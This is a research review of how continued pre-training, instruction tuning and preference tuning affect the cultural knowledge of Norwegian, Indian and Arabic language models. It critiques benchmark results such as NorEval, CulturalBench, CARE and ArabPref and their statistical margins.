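Continued pre-training of the 7B model took about 4,600 GPU-hours, and instruction tuning took 38. A controlled comparison, in which a second copy was tuned on the same number of translated instructions, would have added less than 1% to the total GPU-hours.

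The Mímir Project's *mimir-instruction* page lists 50 items set aside for validation, but a score of 50% on so few has a margin of error of 14 points. A larger outside test would be better, and Nordic organisations, companies and students could run one, since NorwAI offers them both the base and tuned versions of its 7B model.

### The Mímir project

The instructions came from a project about copyright, in which the National Library worked with the University of Oslo and NTNU. Norway's Ministry of Culture and Equality had asked the library for evidence to help it design a scheme to compensate authors whose work is used to train language models.

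*The Mimir Project Technical Report* (National Library of Norway, 2025) describes two main training corpora. The base corpus excludes material protected by Norwegian copyright, while the extended corpus includes it and is nearly twice as large. The project also prepared the instruction set and smaller sets of protected material for further training, and it trained 17 models in all.

The project tuned several base models on the same instructions. Comparing each model before and after tuning measures the effect of the instructions, and comparing the tuned models with one another measures the effect of the text the base models were trained on. But with only one instruction set, the project can't show whether it mattered that Norwegians wrote the instructions.

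The project's main findings concern the earlier text. Adding books and newspapers generally helped, while adding fiction may have made the models worse. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026) cites the project as establishing the "substantial value" of protected text for training. Kopinor represents Norwegian rightsholders, who benefit from that conclusion. Some of the value may also come from the extended corpus being much larger.

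### Idioms and quizzes before and after tuning

*NorEval* (Mikhailov, Enstad and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that grew out of the Mímir project, shows how tuning affects individual models. Two of its 24 datasets are especially relevant to culture.

Each NorIdiom item is an idiom missing its last word, which the model must supply. After "bite på" ("bite on"), the accepted answers are "kroken" (the hook) and "agnet" (the bait). NRK-Quiz-QA contains multiple-choice questions from quizzes by the public broadcaster NRK. About 3,600 are in Bokmål, the more common of Norway's two written standards, and 1,300 are in Nynorsk. In *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian*, Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues describe it as one of a group of datasets created by native speakers. One question is about the meaning of the dialect word "læsta" (woollen socks), so the quizzes test vocabulary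 as well as facts.

The researchers tested five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. None of the tuned versions came from NorwAI, and three are vendors' instruct models, so the results measure the effect of instruction tuning in general, not of native instructions. All the models are old by current standards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Bokmål.

| Model | Idioms, base | Idioms, tuned | Quizzes, base | Quizzes, tuned |
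|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorMistral 7B | 56.1 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| AI Sweden's Llama 3 8B | 31.3 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B | 10.3 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 0.0 | 42.5 | 41.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.7 | 4.3 | 47.4 | 54.2 |

Only Mistral Nemo improved on either test. The other four fell to zero on idioms and lost between 0.4 and 3 points on the quizzes. With 3,600 questions, the margin of error on a difference between two scores is about 2 points, so only Mistral Nemo's gain and the AI Sweden model's loss are clearly larger than chance would explain. The Nynorsk results follow the same pattern, with Mistral Nemo gaining 4.9 points on the quizzes and the others losing between 2.6 and 5.8.

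### Why a tuned model can lose points

A score of zero on idioms doesn't mean that a model has forgotten them. The researchers read 25 of the tuned models' answers to the Bokmål idiom test and sorted them by type of failure:

| Failure | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong language, such as English, Swedish or Danish | 10 |
| Misunderstood the task | 7 |
| Added unnecessary text | 5 |
| Copied the input | 2 |
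| Understood the task but gave a wrong answer | 1 |

The test suits a base model, which only has to continue the text. After "bite på", it can write "kroken" and stop. A tuned model treats the prompt as a message from a user and might reply "Uttrykket er å bite på kroken" ("The expression is to bite on the hook"). A Norwegian reader would accept that answer, but a program that checks for an exact match scores it zero.

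*NorEval* also uses a more forgiving measure, F1, which gives partial credit for matching words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the answer's words that match the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The sentence above has six words, including the one required word, so $P = 1/6$, $R = 1$ and $F_1$ is about 0.29. Even this measure penalises a correct answer for its length.

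The reading comprehension results also suggest that the form of the answer matters. After tuning, all five models improved by 2 to 23 points on Belebele, where the model chooses one of four options, but got worse by 16 to 48 points on NorQuAD, where it has to write a short answer taken from the passage. Tuning is unlikely to have made every model both better and worse at reading Norwegian.

A program scores the quiz questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The model doesn't write a reply, so the quiz losses can't come from answering at length or in English. Tuning does change these probabilities, though. Training mostly in other languages might make the model worse at Norwegian, and training on unfamiliar facts might make it worse at recalling facts it already knew, as in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. The *NorEval* results can't show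 which of these happened, if either did.

A score can also rise without any gain in knowledge of Norway. In the category averages that Gulla and colleagues reprint from *NorEval*, tuning raised NorMistral 7B's score for "Norwegian-specific & world knowledge" from 38.7 to 49.3. But that category combines the NRK quizzes with elementary science questions, such as which of four things is softest. The entire gain came from the science questions, where the model's scores rose by 17 points in Bokmål and 19 in Nynorsk, while its quiz scores fell slightly in both written standards.

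### The larger effect of pre-training text

Four of the base models in *NorEval* are versions of other tested base models after continued pre-training. Their quiz scores show how much that stage contributed:

| Original base model | After continued pre-training | Bokmål quizzes | Nynorsk quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | NorwAI-Mistral 7B | 42.5 → 55.2 | 39.5 → 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | NorMistral 7B | 42.5 → 57.9 | 39.5 → 65.9 |
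| Mistral Nemo 12B | NorMistral 11B | 47.4 → 63.7 | 47.2 → 71.9 |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B | AI Sweden's Llama 3 8B | 50.2 → 55.8 | 47.9 → 58.4 |

Continued pre-training raised scores by 6 to 16 points in Bokmål and 10 to 26 in Nynorsk, while instruction tuning changed them by between −6 and +7 points. This fits the argument in NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* that models trained mainly on material from English-speaking cultures will mirror those cultures in their behavior.

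All four models scored lower on the Bokmål science questions than the models they came from. NorwAI-Mistral scored 55.1%, compared with 80.0% for the original Mistral 7B. The quiz gains were therefore specific to Norwegian material, and some of them came with a loss of general knowledge or of the ability to use examples in the prompt, which the science test included.

This comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from the Mímir instructions, because it included none of NorwAI's tuned models. To match even the smallest gain from continued pre-training in the Bokmål column, tuning on the 4,944 instructions would have to add about 200 correct answers on the 3,600 questions.

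### Native and translated pre-training text

Continued pre-training adds more Norwegian text, which is also largely native. *MultiSynt/MT* compares native and translated pre-training text, and its results suggest that the text's origin matters. The comparison used four models, each with about 2 billion weights and trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The translated text came from English web pages. Tower+ 9B, a large language model built for translation, produced one version, and OPUS-MT, a much smaller system, produced the other.

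The native-text models led on NorIdiom and the NRK quizzes in both Bokmål and Nynorsk. At the end of training, they also led on the average of all 33 *NorEval* tasks.

Missing content is more likely than poor translation to be the main reason for the gap on the quizzes, since English web pages rarely mention Norwegian television or dialect words for socks. In five other languages, an LLM judge rated models trained on Tower+ translations as more fluent than models trained on OPUS-MT translations, but in Norwegian, models trained on either set still trailed on the quizzes.

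In blind comparisons of Bokmål text, raters more often preferred the models trained on translations to one trained on native text. These results suggest that a model can write Norwegian that readers like while knowing less about Norway, though the researchers call them preliminary because there were few judgements in most languages.

Unlike the native texts, the translated texts came from English pages that had passed a strict quality filter. The researchers think this may explain why models trained on translations did better on standard tests in other languages. If so, the filter should have helped the translated-text models in Norwegian too, which makes the native-text models' lead on the quizzes more convincing. However, each model was trained only once, so the experiment can't measure how much the scores would vary by chance.

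## Indian languages: regional models compared with the models they were built on

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) compared six models made for Indian users with six global ones. They found that the Indian models were no closer to Indian values and customs, and that some did worse than the models they were built on. By contrast, further training on local text made models much better informed about Denmark, Poland and Norway.

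The Indian models, which have 7 to 24 billion parameters, were Airavata, Gajendra, AryaBhatta, Nanda, Krutrim-2 and Sarvam-M. The global models were Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma, Aya, Mistral Small 3.1 and GPT-4o. All of these models are old by current standards.

### What the Indian models were tuned on

Most of the Indian models' developers did not use many human-written instructions. The table covers five of the six models. Agarwal and colleagues say only that an Indian company seems to have trained the sixth, Krutrim-2, from scratch.

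| Model | Starting point | Instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | OpenHathi, a Hindi extension of Llama 2 | English sets and machine translations of them, with a small native Hindi part |
| Gajendra 7B | OpenHathi | Not named, but probably includes translated English examples |
| AryaBhatta 8B | Gemma 7B | Differs between versions |
| Nanda 10B | Llama 3 8B, after continued pre-training in Hindi | Includes machine translations that people checked |
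| Sarvam-M 24B | Mistral Small 3.1 | English prompts, some machine-translated, with answers by language models |

Airavata's data is the best documented. In *Airavata*, Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues (2024) list 152,457 Hindi instructions, about 91% of them machine translations of English sets, and call the rest native. That remainder includes 6,055 how-to articles from the Hindi wikiHow and 7,577 prompts from contributors, but the answers to those prompts are Llama 2 70B output translated into Hindi. At most 4% of the Hindi answers are therefore native.

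Bhabha AI names no dataset in the model card for *Gajendra*, but said when announcing the model that it had filtered English examples for translation into Hindi. Sarvam AI describes a much larger effort for *Sarvam-M*, based on 3.7 million English prompts. It translated roughly a third of them into ten Indian languages with its own models and used other models to write the answers. It judged that about 5% of the answers needed an Indian setting and regenerated those with a special prompt. Sarvam AI has since withdrawn Sarvam-M in favour of Sarvam-105B.

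AryaBhatta may be the exception. The card for GenVR's *AryaBhatta GemmaOrca* lists conversation sets and mathematics problems in English and Hindi. The card for another version, *AryaBhatta GemmaGenZ Vikas Merged*, lists 5.5 million Hindi instructions "created entirely by university students", but doesn't explain how students produced so many. Agarwal and colleagues don't specify which version they tested.

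### Measuring values and practices

Two of the tests compare the models' values with those of people who answered large surveys in India and the United States. The World Values Survey has more than 600 questions and covers representative samples in about 120 countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel combined ten of these questions into two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. A country's scores on the two scales give its position on a two-dimensional map. Agarwal and colleagues placed the models on the same map and measured their distance from India relative to the distance between India and the US.

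The second values test uses 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans differ. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers with the percentages of people in each country who chose them.

The other two tests concern practices. One uses 46 questions about India and 20 about the US from CulturalBench, the multiple-choice test of customs. The other uses 29 Indian and 42 American scenarios from NormAd, where the model judges whether somebody's behaviour is acceptable. In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians would find disrespectful. Each scenario has three versions. One names only the country, another adds a relevant value such as hygiene, and the third states the rule itself.

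### Changes in CulturalBench accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues compared the scores of four of the Indian models with those of global models from the same families. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the global model and then for the Indian one. The last two columns show results for cross-lingual prompts, which involve another language besides English.

| Global model → Indian model | India | US | India, cross-lingual | US, cross-lingual |
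|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 | 27 → 29 | 32 → 31 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 | 27 → 39 | 32 → 48 |
| Gemma → AryaBhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 | 40 → 49 | 53 → 65 |
| Mistral Small → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 | 58 → 55 | 70 → 75 |

With ordinary prompts, only AryaBhatta did better on Indian questions than the model it was built on. All twelve models did better on the American questions than on the Indian ones, but the American questions may be easier, so it is safer to compare how much each regional model's scores changed from its base model's. AryaBhatta gained 2.6 points on India and lost 8.5 on the US, so its Indian score rose 11 points relative to its American score. By the same measure, Sarvam-M gained about 3 points, while Gajendra lost 3 and Airavata lost about 6. These results show no consistent effect specific to India.

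The differences are also less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. Each model answered every question 120 times, with the options in different orders. The tests appear to treat all 5,520 answers to the Indian questions as independent, but repeated answers to one question are usually alike. The correction used above for the Danish judgements applies here too, with $m = 120$ answers per question. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the margin of error on Llama 2's score of 57% grows from 1.3 points to about 10. A single question is worth 2.2 points, so Sarvam-M's loss and AryaBhatta's gain each amount to about one question. Gajendra's loss of 12.5 points, nearly six questions, is harder to dismiss.

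The cross-lingual results are more favourable to the Indian models. Airavata beat Llama 2 by 12 points on the Indian questions, and AryaBhatta beat Gemma by 9. Both gained even more on the American questions, so they had probably become better at reading the other language rather than better informed about India.

Sarvam AI's own tests have a similar pattern. Its model scored 75% in Indian languages on MILU, a test drawn from Indian exams, compared with 59% for Mistral Small, a gain of 16 points. It gained 15 points on translations of the general MMLU exam, so by the difference-of-gains formula only 1 point is specific to the Indian exams. The company ran its model with written reasoning switched on, which may account for some of both gains.

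### Etiquette

The largest loss was on NormAd. When the prompt named only the country, Sarvam-M judged 35% of the Indian scenarios correctly, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while Mistral Small scored 61%. On American scenarios, Sarvam-M was 4 points better than Mistral Small, so it may have lost knowledge of Indian norms in particular. Sarvam-M also did worse when the prompt stated the rule, scoring 64% on Indian scenarios and 77% on American ones, compared with 78% and 88% for Mistral Small. Applying a stated rule doesn't require knowledge of India, so Sarvam-M must also have become worse at applying rules or at choosing among "yes", "no" and "neither".

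AryaBhatta scored 10 points lower than its base model on the Indian scenarios and 16 points lower on the American ones. Airavata and Gajendra scored close to chance, but so did Llama 2, the model they were built on, so their scores had little room to fall.

### Closeness to Indian and American opinion

The paper's figures on the opinion questions are more favorable to the Indian models than its conclusions are. A score of 1 means that a model's answers exactly match a country's.

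| Global model → Indian model | Similarity to Indians | Similarity to Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Gemma → AryaBhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Mistral Small → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |

The four Indian models with global counterparts in the table were all closer to Indian opinion than those counterparts. All but Sarvam-M also lost most or all of their lean towards American opinion. Nanda and Krutrim-2, which have no counterpart, leaned towards the US by 0.07 and 0.11.

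The Indian models' greater similarity to Indians may come mainly from spreading probability more evenly across answers, rather than from better knowledge of Indian opinion. People in any country disagree, so a model that spreads its probability will be more similar to both Indians and Americans than one that puts nearly all of it on one answer. Similarity to Americans also rose in every pair, which is consistent with this explanation.

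Agarwal and colleagues also write that an American is a better guide to Indian values than any of the Indian models. This claim can only be based on the cultural map, where most of the models were farther from India than the average American was. On the opinion questions, Americans' similarity to Indians was 0.48, while four of the six Indian models scored between 0.54 and 0.61. That comparison is biased in the models' favour, because the researchers chose questions on which the two countries differ.

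### Prompting

If the models contained knowledge about India that their answers didn't reflect, a better prompt might elicit it. Telling them to answer as an Indian narrowed the average gap between scores on American and Indian CulturalBench questions from 16.1 to 14.4 points. Cross-lingual prompts narrowed it to 14.0 but greatly reduced accuracy, with GPT-4o's score on Indian questions falling from 85% to 64%.

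Asking the opinion questions in Hindi made Llama 3.1's answers more similar to those of Indians (from 0.41 to 0.53), but also to those of Americans (from 0.55 to 0.64). In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) similarly found that mentioning a person's background or using the local language reduced the mismatch between models and public opinion across Asia but did not remove it.

Agarwal and colleagues studied how the models affect real writing by asking 115 Indians to write about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an e-mail asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions, such as pizza and Oprah Winfrey, were not Indian. The model also suggested a barbecue to a participant who had chosen India's Independence Day as a favourite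 festival.

Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian but did not change its writing style, which still included phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

The researchers also measured how closely the finished texts resembled texts Indians wrote unaided. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M, and 0.578 with Sarvam-M and the extra prompt. Sarvam-M's advantage over GPT-4o is small and only just statistically significant. The analysis accounted for differences between the four tasks but apparently not for each person having written four texts, so the uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

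### Three explanations

Agarwal and colleagues favour the explanation that Western material dominates the pre-training text and a small amount of translated Indian-language instructions can't offset it. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pre-training text from that of the translated instructions, because it includes no model tuned on native instructions. It also can't show how much Indian text would have been enough.

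Tuning may also have displaced knowledge the models already had. That would explain why Gajendra lost about 10 points on both countries' questions. Too little Indian content would explain only a failure to improve. Another possible explanation for the loss is the choice of comparison. The global models were all instruction-tuned versions, whereas Airavata and Gajendra descend from a Llama 2 model through OpenHathi and their developers' own tuning. If Meta's post-training prepared models better for multiple-choice questions, the Indian models could score lower without having lost any knowledge.

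Agarwal and colleagues consider the comparison fair because they think instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests without adding facts. But a test score depends on both what a model knows and how well it follows requests. One model, for example, scored lower on INCLUDE after instruction tuning.

Comparing Airavata with Gajendra partly isolates the effect of instruction tuning, since both started from OpenHathi. Airavata scored 7 points higher than Gajendra on the Indian questions and 11 points higher on the American ones. Instruction tuning alone can therefore change scores on both sets of questions by as much as all the training after Llama 2 did. Testing OpenHathi with solved examples in the prompt would show which losses came before instruction tuning.

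Nanda scored 61% on the Indian questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of its starting point, scored 73%. This result is harder to explain, because Nanda went through continued pre-training on 65 billion tokens, including Hindi in several forms. MBZUAI's *Building an AI model that actually speaks Hindi* says that language adaptation can improve a model's handling of everyday background knowledge. The Danish, Polish and Norwegian gains appeared on tests in those languages, but CulturalBench is in English and may miss knowledge that a model absorbed from Hindi text. With cross-lingual prompts, the difference was only 4 points.

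### One average for India

A single Indian average is a questionable target for a country with so many languages, religions and classes. Madhusudan and colleagues (2026) asked people in five regions of India about everyday customs and found agreement across all five on only 39.4% of the questions. The eight models they tested answered 13.4% to 20.9% of the region-specific questions correctly. The models also chose answers from Central and North India 30% to 40% more often than expected, and answers from the East and West less often. In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) also object that existing datasets miss regional and sub-regional culture.

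Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets treat countries as single cultural units, and they call for finer-grained work. They also point out that a model could represent a divided population in several ways, such as presenting several views in each answer or adapting to the user. Their opinion test allows for disagreement because it uses the full spread of survey answers, but a model could match that spread and still give a Tamil user the answer most common in Uttar Pradesh.

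CulturalBench's four-out-of-five rule probably excludes many customs that differ within India. If instructions from Tamil speakers improved a model's knowledge of Tamil customs, its score on the 46 questions might not rise. The objection about regional differences therefore weakens both the negative result and the idea of a national standard. The barbecue is still a mistake, because it suits no region of India.

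### Newer Indian instruction sets

Several teams have since produced instruction data with more Indian content:

| Dataset or model | Size and languages | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pragyaan | 22,500 instructions and 100,000 preference examples in ten languages | Translations and synthetic drafts that people refined |
| UPDESH | 13 Indian languages | Language models, partly using Wikipedia articles on Indian culture |
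| PARAM-1 | About 1 million pairs in English and Hindi | Indian legal, farming, financial and government material, plus selected English instructions |
| IKS-Instruct | 24,795 pairs in seven languages | Material on traditional Indian knowledge for school subjects |

Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues built the *Pragyaan* dataset to address the shortage of cultural content in existing data. Of these datasets, *UPDESH* (2025) best separates local content from local authorship, because a model wrote part of it directly in each language from Indian source material. An improvement from that part would show the value of Indian content, but not of Indian authors. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) mixes so many sources that a good score couldn't be credited to any one of them. *IKS-Instruct* (2026) covers a specialised school curriculum, so it has little to do with everyday conduct such as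 table manners or writing to a manager.

These sets make it easier to test the explanation that Agarwal and colleagues favour, but they don't yet overturn the result. A direct test could take OpenHathi or Nanda before instruction tuning and train one copy on native instructions and another on translated ones, as proposed for Danish. A third copy could train on synthetic instructions with Indian content. People from several regions should write the native instructions, and the test questions would have to be in Indian languages as well as English, with separate scores for each region.

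## Arabic: localised instructions, preference data and safety training

More than 400 million people in 22 countries speak Arabic, so an average for "Arab culture" hides local differences, as an average for India does. Researchers have also published Arabic data for instruction tuning, preference tuning and safety training, which makes it possible to study all three stages of post-training in one language.

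### Localising a translated set

*CIDAR* (Alyafeai, Almubarak and colleagues, 2024) describes 10,000 Arabic instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated 9,109 of them from a filtered selection of Alpaca. The other 891 are questions and answers about the Arabic language from an Al Jazeera website.

About twelve reviewers corrected the Arabic and replaced Western content, for example changing "John Smith" to "Ali Khalid". They edited 64.5% of the translated records. They changed more answers (4,879) than requests (3,202), because replacing one word in a request, such as the name of a US state in a question about tourist sights, can require a new answer. The most common places in the data were the United States and New York before the edits, and Yemen and Egypt afterwards.

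Most of CIDAR still isn't about Arab culture. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) found only 162 culture-specific questions in about 2,000 CIDAR records. Localisation may, for example, have added an Arab name to a record about writing a polite letter but left the task otherwise unchanged.

Alyafeai's team tested the effect of localisation by tuning one copy of AceGPT-7B, a Llama model further trained on Arabic, on CIDAR and another on 9,230 records that were translated but not localised. When asked for a perfume name, the CIDAR version chose one that suits the region, while the other version tended towards English names. The vendor's instruct model, trained on 363,155 instructions, gave an unrequested list of names.

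The evaluation consists of example answers like these, with no scores or blind ratings, so it can't show how often localisation helped. The two training sets also differ by the 891 language questions. MIDB's small gain on the Arabic part of BLEnD is better evidence that revising translations can improve cultural knowledge.

### Learning from a pair of answers

Unlike instruction tuning, preference tuning also gives a model answers to avoid, which could help when a wrong answer sounds plausible. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a user asks about the saying "his face doesn't smile to hot bread". Llama 3.1 8B first answered that a person who lives simply is the one who smiles. After preference tuning, it correctly answered that this is a Lebanese saying about someone who always frowns. A training pair would label the second answer as preferred and the first as rejected.

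Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses this loss for a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$P_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole answer, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. As before, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, scales the difference. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training makes the correct explanation ten times as likely as before and the wrong one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

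The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. If both begin with the same English-style greeting, the terms for the greeting cancel out, so the loss neither reinforces nor discourages it. ORPO, which the Polish team used, would reinforce it. The DPO loss can also fall while the correct explanation becomes less likely, as long as the wrong one becomes less likely by a larger factor.

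A related method, KTO, trains a model on answers individually labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. It makes the desirable answers more likely and the undesirable ones less likely.

### Native ratings in CARE

CARE contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and 31,700 answers rated by native speakers. Some questions come from existing datasets and others from native speakers who had lived abroad. These speakers searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock" to find customs that locals take for granted. Annotators rated answers from nine models from 1 to 10, and the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question formed a training pair.

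The researchers tuned instruct models from four vendors and had GPT-4o compare the tuned models' answers with human references. The table shows average scores out of 10 on 150 Arabic test questions. "General preferences" refers to an Arabic translation of UltraFeedback, a synthetic English dataset about helpfulness and honesty.

| Model | Before | CARE, instruction tuning | General preferences, DPO | CARE, DPO | CARE, KTO |
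|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 | 5.46 | 5.77 | 5.85 | 6.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.62 | 4.70 | 4.85 | 5.06 | 4.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 | 3.44 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 | 1.36 | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.69 |

All four models scored higher after preference tuning on CARE than after instruction tuning on the same questions. But the translated general preferences did almost as well in Arabic. With DPO, CARE's advantage over them was at most 0.22 points, and Llama did no better with CARE. The margin of error on 150 questions is about 0.3, assuming the same spread as for the Japanese humanities questions. Much of the Arabic gain may therefore come from preference tuning in general and not from the cultural content. However, CARE used only about a third as many Arabic pairs as the general data, and its advantage was clearer in Chinese, where Llama scored 4.89 with CARE and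 4.16 with the general data.

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning helps models that already have some cultural knowledge and does little for weak ones. In Arabic, Mistral, the weakest model, did gain the least from DPO, but Llama started well below Gemma and Qwen and gained slightly more than either.

On the outside tests BLEnD and INCLUDE, changes in the Arabic scores ranged from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 1.8. INCLUDE's Arabic questions were an exception to the improvement found elsewhere. Learning which answers native speakers prefer evidently didn't give the models many new facts.

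### ArabPref and the choice of method

Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) present a much larger set, ArabPref, in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*. It has 15,530 training pairs in English and the same number in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language that Arab countries share. Each pair contrasts a preferred and a discouraged behaviour in one of 22 countries.

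Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs using content from English-language travel blogs, embassy advice and CultureBank, a collection of descriptions of customs, rather than from native authors. Native speakers checked the test data but not the training data, and rejected about 15% of the English test pairs. If the training pairs are equally unreliable, some 2,400 of the 15,530 describe behaviour that local reviewers would dispute.

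Rejection rates varied widely by country. Reviewers rejected 112 of 144 pairs for Somalia and 86 of 137 for Djibouti, but none of the 329 for Egypt. Travel writers may know Egypt better, or the Egyptian reviewers may have been more lenient.

The next table shows how GPT-4o rated the cultural appropriateness of Arabic answers on a scale from 1 to 5. PALM is an instruction dataset from native speakers across the Arab world, and Jais is a Llama 2 model adapted for Arabic.

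| Training data and method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Jais 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.89 | 3.40 |
| PALM, instruction tuning | 3.36 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| CARE, DPO | 3.24 | 4.21 | 3.36 |
| ArabPref, DPO | 3.49 | 4.01 | 4.24 |
| ArabPref, KTO | 3.50 | 4.33 | 3.62 |
| ArabPref and CARE, instruction tuning | 3.36 | 3.94 | 4.42 |
| ArabPref and CARE, DPO | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.28 |
| ArabPref and CARE, KTO | 3.37 | 4.32 | 3.86 |

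Llama did best with DPO, Qwen with KTO and Jais with instruction tuning. The instruction-tuning runs also used a learning rate twenty times higher, so the results may reflect learning rate as well as method. Instruction tuning on the combined data lowered Qwen's score for Arabic fluency and grammar from 3.98 to 2.60 but hardly changed its score for cultural appropriateness.

PALM comes closest here to testing natively written instructions, and training on it improved only Llama. This is weak evidence against native authorship, because the test questions resemble ArabPref's training data, not PALM's, and the judge compared each answer with an ArabPref reference.

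Scores for general quality rose at least as much as scores for cultural appropriateness. When trained with both datasets and DPO, for instance, Llama gained 0.70 on general quality and 0.63 on appropriateness. The ratings therefore don't show a specifically cultural gain, although general quality isn't a proper control because the judge gave both scores to the same answers.

ArabPref's multiple-choice test of 992 held-out questions is more demanding, because two of the wrong options usually describe customs in other countries. In Arabic, Qwen improved from 57.6% to 58.7% with both datasets and DPO, well within the 3-point margin of error on each score. Jais improved from 39.4% to 43.1% with both datasets, but reached 45.6% with CARE alone, a small set with native ratings.

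To check whether the benefit came only from having more data, Liang and colleagues drew just 30 ArabPref pairs per country and added them to CARE. They tuned Qwen with DPO and concluded that ArabPref adds something beyond quantity. The appropriateness scores support this in English but not in Arabic:

| Training data | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | 3.89 |
| CARE | 4.28 | 4.21 |
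| ArabPref sample | 4.02 | 3.87 |
| ArabPref sample and CARE | 4.50 | 4.01 |

The combined set was also still larger than CARE alone, so a stricter test would have kept the total fixed by replacing some of CARE's pairs with pairs from ArabPref.

### Examples built from stated norms

The norms in ArabPref are inferred from descriptions of behaviour. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from principles based on Islamic ethics, theology and law, such as distinguishing scholarly consensus from legitimate disagreement. The framework isn't meant to represent what most Muslims believe.

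Over about a year, seven experts questioned existing models and kept the prompts that at least one model answered unacceptably. They then wrote, edited or approved better answers, producing 2,782 instruction pairs. Matching good answers with rejected ones produced 5,386 preference pairs. A language model translated the records so that each existed in both Arabic and English.

The researchers added this data to an existing pipeline with about 2.94 million instructions and 195,000 preference pairs. The new instructions made up only about 0.1% of the total. The researchers then trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that had already received further pre-training in Arabic and English: a baseline without the new data, one with the new instructions, and one with both the new instructions and preference pairs. Three experts compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts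 without knowing which model wrote them.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline vs instructions | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline vs instructions and preferences | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Instructions vs instructions and preferences | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The instructions made a large difference. The preference pairs may have added a little, but the gain was not statistically significant. This is almost the reverse of CARE, where preference tuning did more than instruction tuning. The expert answers explain their reasoning at length, so they may have given the model more to learn from than CARE's shorter answers.

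However, answer length may explain part of the result. The version with the new instructions averaged 340 words per answer and the baseline 152, and longer answers won more often. Some of the extra length was deliberate, because the experts wanted more context and explanation. The judges had also led the teams that developed the framework and wrote the test prompts. They agreed little on individual answers (Fleiss' kappa was 0.14, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), although all three favoured the new data overall.

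The model's knowledge hardly changed. On PalmX Culture, an Arabic multiple-choice test, the baseline scored 58.05%, the version with the new instructions 58.80% and the version with both kinds of data 59.10%. As with the Polish e-mails, a small set of carefully written examples had much more effect on how the model answered than on its knowledge.

### Jais 2: a large mixed recipe

*Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes a well-funded Arabic project that didn't need to separate these effects. Developers at MBZUAI, Inception and Cerebras trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights from scratch on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and 1.6 trillion tokens of other material. They then continued pre-training, tuned the models on over 20 million instruction pairs and finished with DPO.

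The instructions include rewritten data from the first Jais model, public Arabic datasets, synthetic conversations and translations from English. The team also prepared material on poetry, cuisine, Islamic questions and dream interpretation. Its dialect data includes 1.85 million Egyptian and 458,000 Moroccan instructions, written in both Arabic and Latin letters, though some are translations. More than 600,000 translation pairs add to the dialect coverage.

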